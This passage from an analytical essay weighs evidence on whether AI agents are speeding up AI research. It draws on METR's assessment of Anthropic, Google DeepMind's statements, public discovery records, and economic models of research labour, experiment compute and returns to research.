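| Recursive, *autoresearch* task | Five-minute run | 1.3-fold | 2.2 months |
| Karpathy's 20 changes | Larger but still small model | 11% | About four weeks |
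| Recursive, NanoGPT speedrun | Run of under 80 seconds on eight chips | 2.8% | One week |
| AlphaEvolve's kernel | Gemini training | 1% | Under three days |

The largest gain comes from the easiest setting and the smallest from a real frontier model. The case against predicts this pattern, but the amount of earlier tuning explains it at least as well. The speedrun model is also small, but Recursive gained less than 3% on it because people had already worked on it for over a year. Google's engineers had presumably also worked hard on Gemini's kernels. An agent's first few days on a neglected program are therefore weak evidence of what it could add to a mature one, whatever the program's size.

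Each of these contributions is small compared with a year's growth in compute. But a laboratory that found a saving like AlphaEvolve's every week would become about 1.7 times as efficient in a year if the savings multiplied. The number of such findings therefore matters more than any single one, and companies have little reason to publish them all.

### Public records of discovery

If agents were finding improvements at that rate in public, records of algorithmic progress should show it. In August 2026, METR looked for a change around January 2026 in three kinds of discovery. The change was obvious in computer security. Developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the count rose from 6 to 39 by early August. METR thought mathematics had probably sped up too, but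 found this harder to measure.

Algorithmic efficiency, the kind of discovery closest to AI research, showed no clear acceleration. METR followed seven long-running records and found no comparable change in any of them. AI was credited with five contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, which together made up a fairly small part of its progress. The speedrun's records had been falling regularly since September 2025, and METR acknowledges that people may have used AI without saying so. In a contest to train a small image classifier, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which was not exceptional by the contest's historical standards.

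The chess program Stockfish has gained a steady rate of about 50 Elo points a year from better software since 2013. A language model is credited in only one update to its main code. That update made the program 0.6% faster and did not set an Elo record.

METR calls the flat record "somewhat of a puzzle" because Yuksekgonul and colleagues improved the best known results on several problems at little cost. METR suggests that people may have spent much more on searching for vulnerabilities. Language models may also be worse at some kinds of discovery than others, and some of the records are hard to interpret. METR used agents to collect the data and warns that mistakes probably remain.

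Secrecy could matter most for AI research, because laboratories have good reason to keep a cheaper training method to themselves. Outsiders may also have weaker tools, because Anthropic limits how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps with building frontier models. The public record is still evidence against a general surge in algorithmic discovery up to August 2026, but it reveals little about what happened inside the companies with the best agents.

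### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of a laboratory's pace. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

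The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

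METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. If the pace is only 1.3 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.24 of the extra 0.3. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

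Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the project, and one member of its team had turned down a job offer from the company. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it stood to benefit from a report that its research was speeding up.

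METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so bias toward finding one is less likely. He notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Outsiders could miss the change, he explains, because the public models alone are consistent with one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged trend. Only the unreleased models show the faster pace clearly.

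METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. From the public version, she concludes that Anthropic has met its definition of dramatic acceleration, plausibly because AI is automating the research. The definition requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much.

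Figures on programming point the same way but are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and said that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, the models could improve more slowly than researchers' output if experiments limit progress.

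### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In its first account, reported by Decrypt in October 2026, Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant speedup in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The laboratory's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the laboratory attributed this to more compute and organizational investment.

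The News International reports that Kavukcuoglu, in his November interview with the Financial Times, credited AI with helping to speed up the laboratory's releases and increase its capabilities. Faisal (2026) writes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November, and that AI helps its researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

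The two accounts could both be true, since the agents' help may only be making up for ideas that are harder to find. Four releases in five weeks also show how quickly Google can finish and ship related models, which may have little to do with how fast the best one improves. Progress may have sped up after the October report, but a few weeks of releases are not enough to establish a trend.

Google's October figures are more useful than the November interview because they include a measured trend. They also show that agents can write most of a laboratory's code without any visible acceleration, so Anthropic's experience may not be typical. But the companies use different indices, and no outside group has reviewed Google DeepMind the way METR reviewed Anthropic.

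### Lambert's objection

Lambert uses post-training to illustrate his objection that agents improve one score while the best researchers balance many. In his Interconnects essay of March 2026, he wrote that over 90% of the challenge in post-training is gaining the last 1–3% of performance, particularly without making the model worse at other tasks. An automated loop that measures only one score could easily gain those points without detecting losses on other tasks. He expected models to become central to AI development and progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

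The examples from open projects fit Lambert's description. Karpathy's agent, Recursive's system and AlphaEvolve each worked to improve a number that a program could measure quickly. METR's results are partial evidence against his view, because Anthropic's models improved faster on an index built from many benchmarks, which a company can't achieve by lowering a single loss. Lambert could answer that people still chose the goals and combined the results. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic saw signs that this might change soon.

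People who direct agents may therefore avoid the narrowness that limits agents working alone. This supports Lambert's view of what agents can do unaided, but it weakens any argument from that view that progress will be slow.

The index also has limits. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch's. Models may be improving fastest at work that programs can check. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, makes this criticism of METR's assessment and points out that laboratories now train models directly on tasks with checkable answers. Those tasks include coding, so the improvement in coding is real, but it may not extend to deciding what to study.

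Salvaggio cites a study from summer 2026 that supports Lambert on this point. Researchers took questions from human-written NeurIPS submissions that had not yet been published and asked models to investigate them without seeing the papers. The human authors then graded the models' work. The models did badly at choosing hypotheses and deciding what evidence would settle a question, and they kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed.

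METR's estimate doesn't refute Lambert's prediction of roughly linear progress either. If the pace doubled once and then held steady, a graph of capabilities would still be a straight line, only steeper. He would be wrong if the pace kept rising. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is less favourable to Lambert, but Anthropic also removed details of METR's evidence on bottlenecks.

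### Compute and agents rose together

Laboratories acquired more compute and better agents at the same time, so people who think scale matters most and people who expect automation can both cite the faster pace as support for their reading of the bitter lesson. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but researchers also need chips for experiments, and agents that can write many more experiments give a company a reason to run them.

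In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's 80% includes the effect of this extra experiment compute. He uses a model by Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Suppose AI doubles what the researchers can do, and the company doubles its experiment compute to keep up. The labour term then rises by a factor of 1.46 and the compute term by 1.37, so progress doubles. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions gives 44% to AI and 36% to experiment compute.

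Tadepalli infers the rise in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives. If extra chips had quickly become more expensive as the company bought more, it would have bought fewer, and AI would deserve more of the credit for the acceleration. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, reports Tadepalli's calculation that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. It also quotes an Anthropic researcher who felt limited by ideas and compute, no longer by code.

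METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% may both be right, because they can measure different things. Without agents, Anthropic would have had less use for the extra experiment compute and might not have bought it, so removing the agents would also have removed much of the compute's contribution. If Anthropic had kept the agents but not added the compute, it would have lost only the part that Tadepalli attributes to compute.

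Neither answer gives much support to the view that algorithmic research hardly matters. Experiment compute speeds up progress only by helping researchers find better methods, so the progress credited to it also comes from discoveries. The role of compute does support Pandey's point that research needs chips, and it gives supporters of automation a reason not to attribute the whole acceleration to the agents' intelligence.

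Besides agents and chips, new training methods could also explain faster AI progress. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. One successful training method can therefore speed up progress across the industry, whether or not agents helped find it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate their compute. These figures would show whether experiment compute grew as Tadepalli assumes, but if experiment compute and AI's share of the research kept rising together, their effects would still be hard to separate. A laboratory could learn more by giving similar teams the same number of chips but different access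 to agents, then testing each team's discoveries in a larger model.

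## Economic models of research labour and compute

Tadepalli's division of credit at Anthropic rests on a formula in which research labour and experiment compute can partly substitute for each other. Under this formula, a laboratory that kept adding agents would keep getting faster however few chips it had. Pandey's remark that research is compute-bound implies that there is a limit. Economists have a more general formula that allows for both possibilities, depending on the value of one number.

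### The CES function and its ceilings

Economists use the CES production function (short for constant elasticity of substitution) to predict an economy's output from its labour and capital. For AI research it becomes

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, from people or agents. The constant a sets the weight of compute, and K, L and Y all equal 1 today.

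The number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, the formula adds the two, and enough agents could make up for having no chips. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), which Tadepalli used with a = 0.45. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, in the way that extra bakers help a bakery only until its ovens are full.

If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, L^ρ approaches zero as L grows without limit, and Y approaches a^(1/ρ). With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, this limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so unlimited AI labour would make software progress at most 32 times as fast as today. The limit falls to about 6 at ρ = −0.4 and rises to 1,024 at ρ = −0.1. The table also gives the pace for smaller increases in labour, with a = 0.5 throughout.

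| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 1,000 | No limit |

A tenfold increase gives nearly the same result in every row, so a laboratory whose progress has doubled, as Anthropic's may have, can't tell from that alone whether its ceiling is 6 or 1,000.

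The model also gives "compute-bound" a measurable meaning. At the starting point, 1% more compute and 1% more labour each add 0.5% to the pace of research. With ρ = −0.2 and a thousand times the labour, 1% more compute adds 0.8%, while 1% more labour adds only 0.2%. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that laboratories measure these responses by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

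L could rise a long way. Chan and colleagues, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. Models produce about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Frontier companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level agents will cost no more to run than today's models and that OpenAI will devote all its capacity for running models to them.

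Twenty million agents would be worth much less than twenty million researchers if most of the agents had the same ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun in which an agent found improvements cheaply at first but almost stopped finding them after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and their returns diminished much more slowly. METR's curve for the agent comes from a single run, but it fits Lambert's expectation about large numbers of similar agents. In the CES model, this pattern would mean that L grows far more slowly than the number of agents, whatever ρ is.

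### Estimates of ρ

Nobody has a reliable value of ρ for AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100. It replies to an Epoch AI article that used a value of about −0.4, taken from American manufacturing, and argued that a software-driven explosion would stall before efficiency improved tenfold.

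Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the number for AI companies directly. Compute has become much cheaper relative to staff. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee. If r is the price of compute, w the average wage and H the number of staff, the model predicts

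ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant, where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

so the slope of the line reveals σ, and σ reveals ρ. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They found a σ of 2.58, which makes ρ about 0.6. Labour and compute would then be good substitutes, with no ceiling at all.

They also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, so that each experiment becomes more expensive as models grow. They estimated σ at −0.10 in this version. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. The same data therefore support either no ceiling or a ceiling at today's pace, depending on the version used.

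The data are poor as well as few. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu had to fill in many salaries from job advertisements and similar sources. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs took 10%. An incorrect ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. In the second version, the assumption also keeps the number of large experiments constant, even though the study is trying to measure the effect of that input.

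Forethought offers several reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research than in manufacturing. Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, but automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. Their estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that raising every researcher to the level of the best would make progress six times as fast. Estimates of ρ also tend to be closer to 0 over longer periods, perhaps because companies reorganize around whichever input is plentiful. Agents that think quickly might reorganize in days or weeks.

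Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so K in effect rises along with L. A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are those close to the size of the largest training runs, which need more and more compute. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. However, scale-dependent gains from old discoveries could have kept measured progress steady, which weakens this answer.

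Forethought gives the most weight to the argument that there are many ways to improve AI, and a laboratory needs only one that does not depend on large experiments. It could extrapolate from small runs, design better experiments or improve scaffolds. Forethought also finds the ceilings on the speed of progress implausibly low. It doubts that progress would be less than ten times as fast with trillions of superhuman researchers, even on today's chips. This is an intuition informed by conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic could accept the low ceiling instead.

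Forethought thinks that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0 and that limited compute would do little to slow the early stages of an explosion. The table only partly supports this. With a thousand times the labour, progress would be about 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2, compared with 32 times at ρ = 0. A tenfold speedup would still be enormous, but limited compute would have removed about two-thirds of the gain possible at ρ = 0.

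### Returns to research

Even with a high ceiling, progress may stop accelerating because ideas become harder to find. Economists capture this effect in a parameter called the returns to research, written r (not the r used above for the price of compute). Each doubling of the total research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by 2^r.

Once agents do all the research, the threshold for accelerating progress is r = 1. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many agents. If r is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much work, so the doubled workforce finishes it in the same time as the last. Each doubling is quicker than the one before if r is above 1, but takes longer if r is below 1, and the feedback loop then fades out.

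Chan and colleagues calculate how fast the loop could run. They assume that software quality A grows according to

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · L^λ

where λ measures how much extra labour helps, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r = λ/β. If L rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Earlier estimates for three areas of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging the underlying figures gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

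But for two of the three areas, the 90% interval for r extends below 1. If λ is 0.8 and β is 1, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last, and nine doublings would take more than six years, compared with about 17 months at the central estimates.

The calculation also leaves out experiment compute, and including it can reverse the result even when ρ is 0 and there is no ceiling. Suppose λ applies to Tadepalli's mixture, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55, and a laboratory gets no more chips. The effective λ falls from 1.40 to 0.77 and r from about 1.4 to 0.76, so progress slows down. Forethought, however, judged that the returns are comfortably high enough for an explosion when ρ is 0. The conclusion therefore depends largely on whether the published estimates already allow for compute.

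Whitfill and Wu show that if ρ is negative, an r above 1 is no longer enough for progress to accelerate without limit. That requires a negative β, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without any agents, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. This does not contradict Forethought, which asks whether a burst of progress could go far before reaching a ceiling, not whether it could last forever.

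Cunningham and colleagues checked whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do much of the work. For that to happen, the product of three quantities must exceed 1: the return to research, how much research effort rises when models become more capable, and how much capability rises when software becomes more efficient. They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs both roughly triple each year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. The third quantity is about 6.5 when capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

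Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Even if that figure is right and AI had not raised their productivity at all by the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, productivity grew by a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining over that period, though they think the gain per point has been rising. Chan and colleagues cite this result and expect newer systems to be approaching the threshold.

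### Faster software progress and a second compute bottleneck

That conclusion depends heavily on how quickly software improves. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho argues that the usual figure of threefold a year is too low. His best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He puts little trust in any single estimate, because the published ranges for pretraining extend from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

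Faster software progress makes an explosion more likely because it implies that past research effort produced more than economists thought. If efficiency rises tenfold a year while research inputs triple, the return to research is ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold would then drop from 15% to about 7% per point, below the 9% they observed. This is weak evidence that the loop has become self-sustaining, because they consider the fourfold productivity gain very likely an overestimate. Research inputs may also have begun to grow faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months.

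Ho then gives a reason to distrust all these calculations. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, it should have improved about a millionfold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years apart. He doubts that the differences in their algorithms can explain so much. One explanation is better training data, and the other is the scale-dependence that Gundlach and colleagues found in their experiments.

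Earlier models of the explosion either consider research effort alone or combine it with experiment compute. Ho knows of none in which larger training runs themselves produce some of the software progress. If they do, part of the historical value of r reflects scale rather than researchers' work, and r would be lower if training compute stopped growing. Chan and colleagues accept that this could bias the estimates upwards. They also list omissions that could have the opposite effect, including improvements in post-training and the possibility that one brilliant researcher might achieve what any number of mediocre ones cannot.

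This bottleneck is separate from the shortage of experiment compute that Pandey complains about. Agents might find an excellent method with hardly any experiments and still need a larger training run to benefit from it. Cunningham and colleagues compare two formulas for capability, in which A is algorithmic quality and T is training compute. In the usual formula, A × T, better algorithms always help. The extreme alternative is min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Under this second formula, if T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing.

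Ho is inclined to think that limited compute will prevent a dramatic acceleration, and writing the article made him consider an explosion less likely. He still gives roughly a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. Forethought, which wrote to answer the sceptics, gives 10–40% for a similar event, so the two disagree more about the argument than about the probability.

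People who expect an explosion can reply that agents might find methods that help greatly without larger training runs, or many methods that each help a little. Ho suspects that this is hard, because otherwise people would probably have done it already, but he concedes that a data centre full of geniuses might succeed where people have failed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another possibility, that laboratories may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year. Agents that had to improve themselves on a fixed number of chips would have a reason to look for methods suited to small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

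Better data is another way round the bottleneck. Ho notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks data explains this better than scale-dependent algorithms do. An early success was DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with only 3% of the training compute. But somebody had to train BERT first, so such imitation helps laboratories that are behind to catch up more than it helps the leader to advance.

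New tasks for reinforcement learning look more promising, because agents can write them, train a model on them and see whether it improves, without a larger pretraining run. Cunningham and colleagues likewise regard filtering pretraining text as a one-time gain and think AI systems could help produce post-training data. Ho does not know how far this could go, and some improvements in data may depend on scale.

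### Automation beyond software research

The models discussed so far keep the supply of chips fixed, which makes sense for an explosion that lasts a few months, but over several years AI could help increase the supply. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one field make research in others more productive and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the two feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years.

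A singularity here means that the equations reach infinity at a finite date, which no real economy can do. Davidson and colleagues find that a little automation elsewhere can compensate for returns to software research that are too low to produce a singularity on their own. They also find that tasks only people can do need not prevent a singularity if automation spreads quickly enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a newer model that separates progress which lets the same chips do more research from progress which lets agents take over tasks that only people could do. The model leaves the various roles of compute to later work, so it can't be used to determine whether chips or people would limit research more.

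Forethought estimates that the chance of each feedback loop sustaining accelerating progress by itself is about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The two hardware loops have better odds but are slower, because new chips and factories take years, so the early pace of progress will probably depend on software research.

### How fast compute is growing

The case against assumes that compute will keep growing, and so far it has. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, it would rise almost 16-fold in three years, while a quantity that doubles every two years would rise 2.8-fold. But growth has slowed since 2023, when it was roughly sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull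 before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The largest training runs have grown faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. If the largest training run's compute grows fivefold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the share of new chips it needs doubles every year. Starting from 1%, it would need all of them in less than seven years. Longer runs and better use of each chip could postpone this limit, but eventually either chip sales must grow faster or training runs must grow more slowly.

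If compute grew more slowly, each algorithmic discovery would be worth more relative to compute, because compute that grows G-fold a year takes ln g / ln G years to match a g-fold gain. The table applies this formula to a modest discovery and a large one. The last column shows software's share of total progress on a logarithmic scale, assuming that software efficiency improves threefold a year in every case. The bottom row is hypothetical.

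| Yearly growth in training compute | Value of a 1.3-fold gain | Value of a threefold gain | Software's share of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 2.0 months | 8 months | 41% |
| 2.5-fold | 3.4 months | 14 months | 55% |
| 1.5-fold | 7.8 months | 32 months | 73% |

A shortage of chips weakens the argument that larger models will soon make agents' discoveries unimportant, because training those models also requires chips. Anyone who makes that argument while also claiming that research is short of compute has to explain why the shortage affects experiments but not training runs.

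The table probably overstates how much agents would gain, because software progress would not stay at threefold a year if compute growth slowed. Laboratories would have fewer chips for experiments than they otherwise would, and the gains from discoveries that depend on scale would grow more slowly. A gain proportional to C^0.28, where C is training compute, grows by 48% a year when compute grows 4.1-fold a year, and by 29% when compute grows 2.5-fold. Total progress could easily slow even as algorithms came to account for a larger share of it.
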